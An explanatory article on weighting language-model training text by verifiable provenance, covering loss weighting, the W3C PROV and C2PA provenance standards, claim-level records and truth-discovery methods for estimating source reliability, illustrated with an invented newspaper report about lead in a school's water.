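# Weighting AI training text by its verifiable provenance

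## What it means to weight training text by its origin

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it gets nearly all of its abilities from existing text such as web pages, books, computer code and forum threads. Developers choose which text to use and how much of each kind. Weighting by provenance is a proposal to base those choices on where each text came from. Each text would carry a *provenance record*, which is structured data that records who or what made the text, by which steps, and who checked it. Software would turn the record into a number, the *weight*, and texts with a higher weight would have more influence on the finished model. Nobody seems to have trained a model using the whole scheme, though parts of it are in everyday use.

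### How a model learns from text

Before training starts, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up which token actually came next and computes a penalty, the *loss*: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. For a document $d$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the loss is

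$$\ell_d(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers. The program nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

Nothing in this procedure refers to truth. If a thousand pages repeat the same mistake, the model lowers its loss by predicting the mistake.

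*Pretraining* is the long first phase, in which the model is trained on an enormous and mostly unsorted collection of text. *Fine-tuning* comes afterwards and uses far less text, chosen to shape how the model behaves, such as example requests with good answers or people's rankings of the model's own replies. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that different people contribute to each phase. People whose web writing is used in pretraining often don't know they contributed, while paid annotators supply the judgments later treated as "human preferences". Provenance is therefore easier to establish for annotators' work, because the developer who pays them can find out who wrote what, whereas pretraining text tends to come with little more than a web address.

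The proposal changes the quantity that training lowers. If $r_d$ is the provenance record of document $d$, the total becomes

$$L(\theta) = \sum_d w(r_d)\,\ell_d(\theta).$$

In ordinary training, every $w$ equals 1. A weight of 2 doubles a document's contribution to the gradient. Doubling all the weights amounts to taking bigger steps, so only the ratios between weights favor some texts over others. Developers therefore usually divide each weight by the average. The loss above adds up over tokens, so at equal weights a book has far more influence than a forum post. Giving them equal influence requires first dividing each document's loss by its length.

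Weighting training examples adds little computation. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies a separate weight to every training example in a task where a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. A helper model predicts the answer from the second sentence alone. If its prediction is confident, the example probably contains a giveaway, so it gets a lower weight. Training took about three hours on one graphics card with or without the weights. These weights are computed from the text itself, but provenance weights need information from outside the text, and gathering it takes more work than applying the weights.

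### Four ways to apply a weight

The crudest method is to exclude text, which gives it a weight of zero. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a small model with a fully auditable training run, reports two such filters. One kept only the pages with an educational score of at least 3 from a collection of educational web pages, roughly a quarter of the total. The other kept only permissively licensed files of up to one megabyte from a collection of computer code.

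A developer can also sample a text more or less often. The blog post *ChatGPT is awesome and scary* recounts that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 went through English Wikipedia 3.4 times during training but was never trained on some of the filtered web crawl. The Open-1B team favored no source. It sampled each one in proportion to its size, so the model went through every source at the same rate and no document was repeated.

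Or the developer can leave the sampling alone and multiply the loss. On paper this looks like the same thing, since showing a text twice and doubling its loss both double its average push. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, show that the two come apart. They write $m_i$ for the share of subject $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples, $\hat g_i^{(n)}$ for the slope of the loss as estimated from $n$ of them, and $\eta$ for the step size. The two updates are then

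$$\Delta\theta_{\text{remix}} = -\eta \sum_i m_i'\,\hat g_i^{(Bm_i')}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{reweight}} = -\eta \sum_i m_i w_i\,\hat g_i^{(Bm_i)}.$$

Changing the mixture from $m_i$ to $m_i'$ changes both how strongly a source influences training and how many examples are used to estimate that influence, which affects how noisy the estimate is. Scaling the loss changes only the strength. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of general-knowledge and mathematics text in a ratio of seven to one. Doubling the loss on the mathematics text, without changing the data, raised the score on a test of school mathematics problems from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on a broad knowledge test also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27, though much larger multipliers eventually reduced knowledge. Li and colleagues weighted whole subjects, which is very different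 from giving each document a separate weight based on its history. Still, a proposal to give some text more weight is incomplete until it specifies the method, because the choice of method can change the result.

The remaining method, labelling, leaves $w$ out of the formula. The developer puts a note, such as the document's web address or a verdict on its reliability, before the text and trains the model to predict the text given the note. Researchers call this *metadata conditioning* when the note holds information about the document. The text keeps its full influence, and the model can learn which kinds of text go with which kinds of note. Users later supply the note they want.

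A false page with a weight of 0.2 still pushes the model towards the falsehood, but a fifth as strongly as it would with a weight of 1. Labelling the same page "false" could instead improve the model's picture of what false pages look like. However, nobody controls what meaning the model learns for the label. If most of the pages labelled "true" come from encyclopaedias, the label may come to mean "sounds like an encyclopaedia".

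### Two bets

The proposal rests on two separate bets, and either could pay off without the other.

One bet is that human decisions signal value. A *human decision* is a recorded step at which a person chose, wrote, changed or approved something in the text. People's attention is limited, so an editor's choice to rework and keep a paragraph is evidence of value that an unread paragraph lacks. The other bet is that external confirmations signal truth. An *external confirmation* is a check of the content by someone or something other than its author, as when a second laboratory repeats an experiment or a program passes its tests.

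When a model writes a mathematical proof and a proof-checking program accepts it, the proof's record contains almost no human decisions but about the best confirmation available. A private diary's record contains many human decisions and almost no confirmation. A single number $w(r)$ has to rank the two, but the formula doesn't determine which should rank higher.

The two bets, that human decisions signal value and that confirmations track truth, also fail in different ways. People put a lot of deliberate work into propaganda, so a worthless text can have a long trail of human decisions behind it. Ten newspapers that reprint one agency report may look like ten confirmations, but none of them has checked the report. Testing the first bet requires training models with and without the weights and comparing them. For the second, it may be enough to take claims with known answers and check how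 many of the confirmed ones are true.

In a preprint, Gregory Caldwell Beier, who lists an affiliation with the company Susarb, suggests another signal, the liability an author faced for being wrong. Beier complains that training treats a Reddit comment on nuclear physics and a peer-reviewed safety audit as nearly equivalent. Liability is attractive because it is hard to fake, but it also biases the text, since authors who fear a lawsuit leave things out as well as taking more care to be accurate.

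### Origin, truth, usefulness and licence

Both bets infer one property of a text from another, which only makes sense if the properties are distinct. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating, on a particular date, that its product is safe. A valid digital signature would make the statement's origin about as certain as possible, but it would be no evidence that the product is safe. The statement may still be useful for training, if only because a model should know how companies write about their products. Whether the company permits anyone to copy the statement into a training set is a question of licence, and has no bearing on the statement's origin, truth or usefulness.

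Filters in use usually test only one of these properties. The educational score in the Open-1B run estimates how useful a text is. The licence filter checks permission, and the team applied it to code but not to the web pages. Neither filter establishes who wrote a text or whether it is right. Even permission is often unclear. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, describes an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets that drew attention to public datasets with unspecified licences.

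### Where the idea comes from

Archivists have worked with provenance since the nineteenth century, when French and Dutch archives adopted the rule that records from one creator stay together, in the order the creator kept them. A letter is easier to interpret next to the rest of its file. Historians added source criticism, in which they ask who wrote a document, when, and for whom, how the writer could have known what it says, and whether independent witnesses agree. The question about witnesses is a recognisable precursor of external confirmation.

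Neither tradition turns the answers into a score, however. Archivists use provenance to decide how to read a record, so a forged charter stays in the archive as good evidence about forgers. Using provenance to decide how much a record should count is new.

Archival ideas reached AI mainly through dataset documentation. *New Open-Access Article* (2026), a University of Pittsburgh notice about an article by the information scholar Frances Corry, credits archival theory with shaping how AI researchers describe their datasets, including the template "Datasheets for Datasets". Some archivists now worry about AI training on archival material. *Memory Without Origin* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, argues that archives should set provenance conditions before anyone trains on their holdings, since otherwise the knowledge will circulate with no traceable origin.

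Computing contributed the practice of logging what happens to data. Hohensinner and colleagues separate *data provenance*, meaning where data came from and how it was created, from *data lineage*, meaning how it changed afterwards, as when many people revise a Wikipedia entry over the years. Weighting needs both, joined into a *provenance chain* from the first source to the version used in training. It also requires choosing a level of detail, because a record that is accurate for a website can be badly wrong about one comment on it. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish levels from the open web down through datasets, documents and sentences to tokens.

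The direct forerunner within AI is Oleg Trott's proposal in *Recursion in AI is scary but let's talk solutions*. Trott observes that much text on the internet is wrong and that a model trained on it will be untrustworthy. The proposal is to label some of the text "true" and some "false", and leave the rest "unknown". When the model generates text, the operator fixes the label at "true". Trott expects that as models improve they will get better at connecting the labels to the text, so a modest number of labels could have a large effect. A token on its own is neither true nor false, so in practice the labels would have to attach to sentences or paragraphs.

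One commenter on the post liked the idea of recording the source and epistemic status of all training data, but doubted that it was "a knockdown solution to model reliability". They suggested an experiment that would sort a public collection of web text into clusters, have a language model describe each cluster and estimate its factual validity, and show those descriptions during training as context that the model does not have to predict.

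Trott's scheme leaves open the hard question of who decides what is true. Provenance weighting replaces it with the easier question of who checked a claim and how. A record of those checks can be accurate even when the claim is false.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further than anyone else has. Its design converts all training text into two kinds of statements. Measurements, executed computations and proven results are entered as facts. Nearly everything else is entered as a "communication act", a record that someone claimed x, with the source and date. Yoshua Bengio, who founded the nonprofit LawZero to pursue the design, explains in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that text is sorted by its source, and that even claims in scientific papers are treated as communication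 acts, like tweets. This is stricter than provenance weighting, which would give a well-replicated paper a higher weight than a tweet. It is also more generous in one way, because the tweet keeps its full value as evidence that someone posted it.

Bengio concedes that few texts will qualify as fact. The proposed fix is to have the model consider "x is true" as one possible explanation of why somebody wrote x. When an audience member asked about attackers who plant false text, part of Bengio's answer was that developers must make sure a page really comes from the site it appears to, so this design also depends on checkable origins. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that returns the probability that a statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model returns the probability of the next word. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the sorting step but no finished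 algorithm.

### Why machine-written text made the question pressing

For most of the web's history, people could guess that a person had written a page without any record of its origin, because readable prose took effort and few programs could produce it. An article's existence was some evidence of a human decision, and fluent writing was a rough sign of care. Developers relied on this kind of evidence when choosing training text. For example, OpenAI chose part of GPT-3's web text by following links that Reddit users had voted up, using the votes as a crude, free record of human approval.

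Because of language models, a fluent page may now reflect no human decision beyond an instruction to produce many pages like it. Software can also post links to the page and vote for them. As such pages make up more of the web, filters that judge text by how it reads become less reliable.

Developers also train on model output deliberately, and Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this adds a second layer of unknown sources. Whoever trains the new model may know exactly which older model generated a text but not what that model was trained on, so biases and proprietary material can pass unseen from one to the next. Repeated training on model output can also reduce a model's quality and variety, an effect researchers call *model collapse*.

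Machine origin does not make a text false, as the machine-written proof shows. *Unrecorded text*, which has no provenance record, is harder to weight because it includes nearly everything that people have written so far. $w$ has to assign the same weight to a careful forum post from 2009 and a page that a model churned out last week, since neither has a record. A weight near zero would remove most human writing from training, while a weight near one would give spammers no reason to attach a record.

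## What a record for one text would contain

Take an invented article in a local newspaper about lead in a school's drinking water. Its history has seven steps:

1. On 3 March, laboratory A tests the school's six taps. Water from the kitchen tap contains 24 micrograms of lead per litre, and water from the other five contains almost none.
2. On 5 March, a reporter writes a draft that gives the kitchen reading. The draft also quotes an unnamed council employee, who says the council has known about the lead since January.
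3. On 6 March, the reporter asks a language model to tidy the prose. The model shortens "one of the school's six taps" to "the school's taps".
4. The editor reads the new version and approves it.
5. The newspaper publishes it that afternoon.
6. On 20 March, laboratory B, which has no connection to laboratory A or the newspaper, takes a fresh sample from the kitchen tap and finds 22 micrograms.
7. On 23 March, the newspaper corrects the article: only one tap had lead in its water.

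The editor's approval is a real human decision, but it let an error through. The retest externally confirms only the kitchen reading and has no bearing on what the council knew.

### The skeleton

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such histories, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). It describes every history using three types of thing. An *entity* is anything with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organization or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened. A *derivation* links a new entity to the older one it came from.

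Because an entity's fixed aspects can't change, a revised text is a new entity. The water report is therefore at least three entities (the draft, the tidied version that the newspaper published, and the corrected version), and a check of one doesn't automatically carry over to the next. In PROV's notation, with "ex:" in front of the invented names, the language edit looks like this:

```
entity(ex:draft)
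entity(ex:tidied)
entity(ex:prompt, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
agent(ex:reporter, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(ex:model, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
activity(ex:tidy, 2026-03-06T09:10:00, 2026-03-06T09:11:00)
used(ex:tidy, ex:draft)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:tidied, ex:tidy)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:tidy, ex:model, ex:prompt)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:model, ex:reporter, ex:tidy)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:tidied, ex:draft, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])
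```

The reporter's instruction to the model appears as a *plan*, PROV's term for the steps an agent intends to follow. The `actedOnBehalfOf` line means that the reporter keeps some of the responsibility.

A result isn't necessarily derived from everything used in making it. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. If the reporter read a council press release and took nothing from it, the record should show a use but no derivation. Under PROV, whoever writes the record makes that judgment. The laboratory's report is an easier case because PROV has a special kind of derivation for a *primary source*, meaning something produced by an agent with direct knowledge of the topic at the time.

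PROV can also record the editor's approval. In one of the standard's examples, an approval document ends an editing activity. If the newsroom's software logs when the editor opened the article and when they approved it, those times give a rough idea of how much attention the editor gave it.

PROV can only partly describe the retest. It can record that Laboratory B's test was an activity that produced a report, and that the newspaper's article prompted the test. It has no relation for confirming or disputing, so a retest that found 22 micrograms of lead and a retest that found none would have the same structure. PROV allows custom attributes, such as `ex:outcome="confirms"`, but other people's software won't be able to interpret them unless everyone first agrees on what they mean.

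Corrections have a similar problem. PROV can mark the corrected article as a revision and the old one as *invalidated*, but invalidated only means no longer available. The standard's examples include a Picasso painting lost in a plane crash and a bar offer that expired after happy hour. An article that a newspaper withdrew because it was false would get the same mark as one it deleted to save space.

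PROV also has *bundles*, which are named sets of statements that have their own provenance. The newspaper's account of the retest and laboratory B's account can go in separate bundles, each attributed to whoever wrote it. This separation is useful because the newspaper's claim that an independent laboratory confirmed its story is weaker evidence than the laboratory's own confirmation. But PROV only defines how to describe a history, so it doesn't stop anyone from writing a bundle and attributing it to laboratory B.

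### A signed manifest

The most developed standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard initially focused on photographs and video, and did not support unstructured text until version 2.3 in December 2025. For such text, the record is encoded in invisible characters.

In that version of the specification, C2PA (2026) defines a manifest with three layers. *Assertions* are labelled statements about a file, such as what software did to it. The *claim* lists the assertions, with a hash of each, and identifies the program that made the manifest. (A hash is a short code computed from some data, and any change to the data changes the code.) The *signature* covers the claim and, through the hashes, every assertion on the list. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) describe the signature as evidence of which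 tool made the manifest and of any later tampering. A C2PA claim is a signed list, which is different from a claim in the ordinary sense, such as "the water contains lead".

A simplified manifest for the article as published on 6 March might read:

```
claim
  generator:             newsroom publishing system
  created assertions:    hard binding, ingredient, actions
  gathered assertions:   headline and byline, identities, permissions
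assertions
  hard binding:          hash of the article's text
  ingredient:            the reporter's draft (parentOf)
  actions
    c2pa.opened          ingredient: the reporter's draft
    c2pa.edited          software agent: language model
                         source type: compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
    c2pa.published
signature                key of the publishing system, with a time-stamp
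```

The *hard binding* ties the manifest to this exact text. The *actions* record the text's history, and a standard manifest has to begin with either `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened`. The draft would have its own manifest, which begins with `c2pa.created` and a *source type*, a code for how the content was made. The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for programmers, *Writing assertions and actions*, lists the codes, including `digitalCreation` for human work with non-generative tools and `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` for model output. A weighting scheme would ideally rely on the source type more than on almost any other field. In the example, the reporter's word processor sets it, but can't detect whether the reporter composed the draft or retyped it from a chatbot in another window.

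The language edit doesn't fit the codes neatly. `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` covers generated material combined with other material, and `algorithmicallyEnhanced` covers minor corrections by an algorithm. The second code would have been an honest choice because the reporter asked for minor corrections, but the model changed what the article claimed. C2PA's glossary defines a change that alters meaning or intent as an *editorial transformation*, but nobody at the newspaper knew on 6 March that the model had made one.

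The history may also have gaps. Version 2.3 recommends, but does not require, marking each list of actions as complete or incomplete. A newspaper that left out the AI edit could still produce a well-formed manifest.

*Ingredients* are earlier files that went into the new one. If an ingredient has its own manifest, the software should copy that manifest into the new file. This forms C2PA's provenance chain, and a validator checks each manifest in turn. C2PA offers three ways to describe an ingredient's relationship to the new file. `parentOf` fits the draft, which is the parent of the published version. `componentOf` is for a part placed inside the new file, and `inputTo` is for material fed into a process such as a model. None of these fits the laboratory's report well, because the reporter only read it and put one number from it into a sentence.

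The claim lists its assertions in two groups. The signer vouches for the *created* assertions. The *gathered* assertions came from somewhere else, and the signature only protects them from later changes. C2PA specifies that information typed in by a person belongs among the gathered assertions. This is sensible for a camera maker, who can't vouch for a photographer's captions. It is awkward for provenance weighting, because an editor's note such as "I checked this against the laboratory's report" is the kind of human decision the scheme is meant to reward, and the signer wouldn't vouch for it.

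The record does not show whether the text is true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data are "good" or "bad". A validator checks that the assertions belong to the file, have the right form and have not been tampered with. C2PA handles trust in the signer separately, with a list of approved certificate issuers. The manifest of the 6 March article passes every check, even though the article wrongly implies that all the school's taps had lead in their water.

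The original article also keeps passing the checks after the correction. The corrected article gets a new manifest that lists the old version as an ingredient, so anyone who has the new version can trace it back to the old one. The old manifest doesn't link to the new one, because the newspaper signed it more than two weeks before the correction existed. A website that copied the article on 7 March still holds a file with a valid manifest and no sign that anything was wrong. The manifest lapses when the signing certificate expires unless it has a trusted time-stamp, which can keep it valid indefinitely. If it lapses, the record might be useless to a developer who collects the article for training years later.

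### Names, permissions and endorsements

Until 2024, a C2PA manifest could identify the people involved. Version 2.0 removed named humans from the core standard, along with its assertions on endorsements and on AI training. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the standard now focuses on identifying the application, service or device that signs. To identify people and organizations, it recommends the specifications of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which hosts the group, says on its page *Creator Assertions Working Group* that the aim is to let creators express "individual and organizational intent about their content".

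For the water report, the most useful of these is the identity assertion. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines it as one in which a person or organization signs a list of other assertions in the same manifest, which must include the hard binding. In one of its examples, a photojournalist signs for her pictures and edits, a photo editor signs for his own edits, and the news organization's identity appears on the result. The reporter could likewise sign for the draft, and the editor for the version they approved. Under the specification, such a signature indicates that the person helped produce the work or authorized it, which reasonably describes an editor's approval.

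How far a name can be trusted depends on who confirmed it. For individuals, the Content Authenticity Initiative describes an *identity claims aggregator*, a service that collects confirmations of identity from sources such as social media sites and ID-checking companies and ties them to one file. A reporter confirmed only through a social media account and a reporter with a verified passport could therefore both have valid identity assertions.

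Laboratory B doesn't fit this scheme well. The suggested roles are creator, contributor, editor, producer, publisher, sponsor and translator, and none of these describes an outside checker that took no part in producing the article. The specification allows other roles, with a warning that software may not understand them. Timing is also a problem, because a signature has to be in the same manifest as the assertions it covers. The laboratory can't add its signature to the manifest of 6 March, so the newspaper would have to issue a new one.

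The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Endorsement Assertion* (2024) defines an endorsement as a signed, time-limited permission for another party to publish, transcode or repackage the endorser's files. The newspaper might give one to a company that distributes its articles. The endorsement isn't tied to any particular article, and nobody has to read anything before granting it, so software that counted endorsements as confirmations would give text extra weight because of a distribution contract.

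The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Metadata Assertion* holds descriptive details that the core standard no longer accepts. The group's training and data mining assertion is the only place in the manifest where the newspaper can state whether developers may train on the article. It has separate entries for training generative models, training other models, running a model on the content, and data mining, each with the value `allowed`, `notAllowed` or `constrained`.

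A later manifest can also *redact* assertions from an earlier one. CAWG describes a human rights group that removes the name of a woman who filmed violence at a protest, because publishing it could put her in danger. The software has to record the redaction, and it may not remove the list of actions or the hard binding. The designers of a weighting scheme would have to decide how to treat such gaps, because always lowering the weight for a missing name would give less weight to text from people who have good reason to withhold theirs.

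| Step | PROV | C2PA manifest with CAWG assertions | No standard field for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | Primary source of the draft | Ingredient, though the categories fit poorly | Whether the draft reports it correctly |
| Draft | Entity, activity and person | `c2pa.created`, source type, reporter's signature | Whether the reporter copied it from elsewhere |
| AI edit | Software agent, plan and revision | Edit action, software agent, source type | Whether the meaning changed |
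| Approval | Document that ends the editing | Editor's signature and role | What the editor checked |
| Publication | Activity by an organization | `c2pa.published`, publisher's signature | |
| Retest | Activity and report by laboratory B | Custom assertion only | Which claim it tested, and with what outcome |
| Correction | Revision, and invalidation of the old text | New manifest with the old text as an ingredient | A notice that reaches old copies |

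The row for the retest includes a custom assertion. C2PA lets anyone define new assertions under their own web domain, so the newspaper could add one with laboratory B's result. A validator would check that nobody had altered it, and would otherwise ignore it. Existing formats can therefore carry a confirmation, but they lack a shared way to express one, which a developer would need to process millions of them.

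### One record per article, or one per claim

So far each record has described a whole article, but both standards can also describe parts of one. A PROV entity can be a single sentence, and C2PA versions 1.4 and later can mark regions within PDF, Office and e-book files so that an assertion applies to one passage. But a passage is only one place in a file, and the kitchen reading might appear in the headline, the second paragraph and a caption, and again in other newspapers that pick up the story.

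Scientists have tried making the claim itself the unit. In 2010, Paul Groth, Andrew Gibson and Jan Velterop described the *nanopublication*, which has been used mostly in the life sciences. It has three parts. The assertion is one small claim in machine-readable form, typically a subject, a relation and an object. The provenance records where the claim came from, and the publication information records who made the nanopublication, when, and under what licence. (In C2PA, an assertion is about a file rather than the world.) For the water report, the assertion would be that the kitchen tap's water contained 24 micrograms of lead per litre on 3 March, and the provenance would be laboratory A's test.

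Laboratory B could publish its own nanopublication, with a reading of 22 micrograms on 20 March. Whether this confirms the first one depends on how the claim is worded, so someone has to state which claim the retest supports. A fresh sample is only indirect evidence for the exact reading on 3 March, but strong evidence that the kitchen tap has a lasting problem with lead. If laboratory B had instead tested water left over in laboratory A's bottle, the result would be strong evidence for the 3 March reading but only indirect evidence of a lasting problem.

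Tim Clark, Paolo Ciccarese and Carole Goble proposed a format with room for that in 2014. Their *micropublications* link claims to data, methods and other claims, and the links can mark support or challenge. Fact-checkers have a simpler tool called ClaimReview, a set of labels for web pages that identify the claim under review, who made it and the verdict. With ideas from all of these, the missing record of the retest might be:

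```
claim checked:     water from the school's kitchen tap contains
                   more than 20 micrograms of lead per litre
appears in:        the article of 6 March, second paragraph
checked by:        laboratory B (signed)
ties to author:    none declared
material:          fresh sample, 20 March
method:            reference to the laboratory's procedure
result:            22 micrograms per litre
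relation:          supports
```

The council employee's allegation would have two records of its own, neither with any confirmations. One would be for the claim that an employee made the allegation, which the reporter's notes might confirm. The other would be for the claim that the council knew. The design by Bengio and colleagues relies on the same distinction when it treats most text as evidence that somebody claimed something.

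A record for the whole article loses this, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose the article has 400 tokens, of which 80 report the kitchen reading and 320 contain the allegation and other unconfirmed material. Suppose also that a scheme would give confirmed text a weight of 2 and unconfirmed text a weight of 0.5. If the article can have only one weight, the value that keeps the total the same is

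$$\bar w = \frac{80 \times 2 + 320 \times 0.5}{400} = 0.8.$$

The kitchen reading then has 40% of the influence that the scheme intended, and the allegation has 160%. Before the retest, the whole article would have had a weight of 0.5, so laboratory B's work on the water has raised the weight of the allegation about the council by 60%. Someone could exploit this to spread a falsehood by surrounding it with facts that are easy to confirm. Using the weakest claim's weight for the whole article would prevent this, but then the retest would have no effect, and most investigative journalism would get the lowest weights.

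In principle the fix is easy, because the training loss is already a sum over tokens and each token's term can have its own weight. Giving the allegation a low weight reduces how strongly the model is trained to reproduce it, while keeping it as context for predicting the words that follow.

It is hard to tell which tokens belong to which claim. "The council has known since January that the kitchen tap's water contains lead" combines a confirmed claim with an unconfirmed one. Other sentences make no sense without the ones around them, and a lot of valuable text, such as fiction or a conversation about grief, makes few checkable claims. People can't split up billions of documents by hand, so a language model would have to do it. That adds another machine step to the record, which could introduce the same kind of error as turning one tap into six.

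Human decisions and confirmations also cover different amounts of text. An editor approves a whole article, while a laboratory tests a single reading. It therefore seems sensible to keep one signed manifest recording the whole document's origin and the decisions behind it, and to add separate records for the few claims that somebody has checked. Text without checkable claims could still have a complete manifest, and nobody would need to split an article into claims until a confirmation arrived.

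## Formal models for turning a record into a weight

Once a claim has a record of who checked it, software still has to turn that record into a number. One way to do so is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. It starts with the *prior odds*, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, before anyone looks at the record. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio* $\lambda_i$:

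$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid r)}{P(\text{false} \mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \lambda_1 \times \cdots \times \lambda_k, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{P(\text{confirmation } i \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{confirmation } i \mid \text{false})}.$$

A checker who confirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a ratio of 4. Someone who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval changes nothing. Failed checks belong in the product too. If the 80/20 checker rejects a claim, the ratio is 20/80, or one quarter, which cancels one confirmation.

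With even prior odds and three independent confirmations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds are $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ to 1, and the probability is 64/65, or 98.5%. If two of the three copy the same report, those two count as one, so the odds fall to 16 to 1 and the probability to 16/17, or 94.1%. The chance that the claim is false almost quadruples, from 1.5% to 5.9%. These numbers are illustrative, and the prior matters as much as the checks. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 100 reaches a probability of only 39% after three independent confirmations.

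Usually nobody knows for certain whether one report copied another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, handle this by counting only the "independent fraction" of each vote. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a newspaper copies from another, and that copiers copy 80% of what they publish. The chance that this particular confirmation is a copy is then 0.4, so it counts as 0.6 of a vote, and its ratio shrinks from 4 to $4^{0.6} \approx 2.3$. This is a shortcut. For the 80/20 checker, the exact ratio is

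$$\frac{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.8}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 1.7,$$

because a copy of a confirmation agrees with it whether the claim is true or not. Here the shortcut still gives a possible copy too much credit.

Checks can also fail together without any copying, as when two laboratories use the same badly calibrated instrument. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that allow for correlations broader than copying, as well as chains of copying and several sources copying from one. AI checkers have this problem too, since models trained on similar text may share mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) applies methods of this kind to AI agents.

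### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The most direct way to measure a likelihood ratio is to give a checker claims with known answers. *Truth discovery*, a branch of database research, deals with the harder problem of estimating which sources are reliable and which claims are true at the same time, using little more than the pattern of agreement between sources.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only source 1 gets all five right. Sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, which gets three wrong. A majority vote among the first three sources gives four correct answers and one tie, but adding the two copiers makes the majority wrong about three of the five.

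Their method gives each source an accuracy $A$, the share of its values that are true. If a question has one true answer and $n$ equally likely false ones, a source's vote multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{nA}{1-A}.$$

The formula includes $n$ because independent errors tend to scatter across different false answers. With five possible false answers, a source that is right only 40% of the time still has a factor of 3.3. In the example, the three sources that don't copy each name a different employer for the researcher with the tied vote. If their accuracies are assumed to be 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, the answer from the most accurate source gets a probability of about 0.9.

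Shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying. Suppose two sources are each 80% accurate and each question has 100 possible false answers. If the sources are independent, they will give the same false answer with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 / 100 = 0.0004$. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, the probability is about 0.16, or 400 times higher. A shared true answer is only 1.2 times as likely under copying, so it is very weak evidence. So if a dozen newspapers all repeat the water report's error about "the school's taps", they probably got it from one place.

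Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. Majority voting got 71% of the author lists right. Allowing for differences in the stores' accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Treating similar author lists as partial agreement added two more points. A vote among only the stores that others copied most was right just 58% of the time. The test was small, and author lists are much tidier than prose, but the result suggests that correcting for copying can improve accuracy more than rating the sources does.

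### Where circularity enters

The software estimates a source's accuracy from which of its claims are true, and estimates which claims are true from the accuracy of the sources that make them. Copy detection adds another loop, because it depends on which shared answers are false. The software starts with equal accuracies, estimates copying, truth and accuracy in turn, and repeats until the numbers settle. They don't always settle, because a change in the estimated true answer can reverse the apparent direction of copying, which may change the answer back. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) found that scores on the bookstore data varied slightly between 20 identical runs, because sources tied on their probability of copying could be ordered differently.

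A more serious problem is that the calculation can settle on the wrong answer. If enough sources repeat a falsehood, the software treats it as true, rates those sources as accurate and lowers the ratings of sources that disagree. Because the shared error now counts as a shared truth, it is no longer evidence of copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava warn about this and therefore correct for copying from the first round. That correction helps with copied errors but not with a mistake that most sources make independently.

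Outside information can break the loop. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a Google project, applied truth discovery to 2.8 billion simple facts that software had extracted from more than two billion web pages. The model separates a page's own errors from errors made in reading it, because the reading errors were far more common. When every source started with the same accuracy, the average squared error of the truth estimates was 0.105. It fell to 0.054 when the starting accuracies came from Freebase, a public database of facts. However, the researchers also judged the results largely against Freebase, so some of the improvement may only reflect agreement with the data used to set the starting accuracies. Someone designing a weighting scheme would also have to choose whom to trust at the start, and whoever makes that choice would have a lot of influence over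 every later score.

Google's model produced trust scores for 119 million pages, and they had little to do with popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how heavily other pages link to a site, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The team also manually checked 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films scored high because it repeatedly stated that the films are in Hindi.

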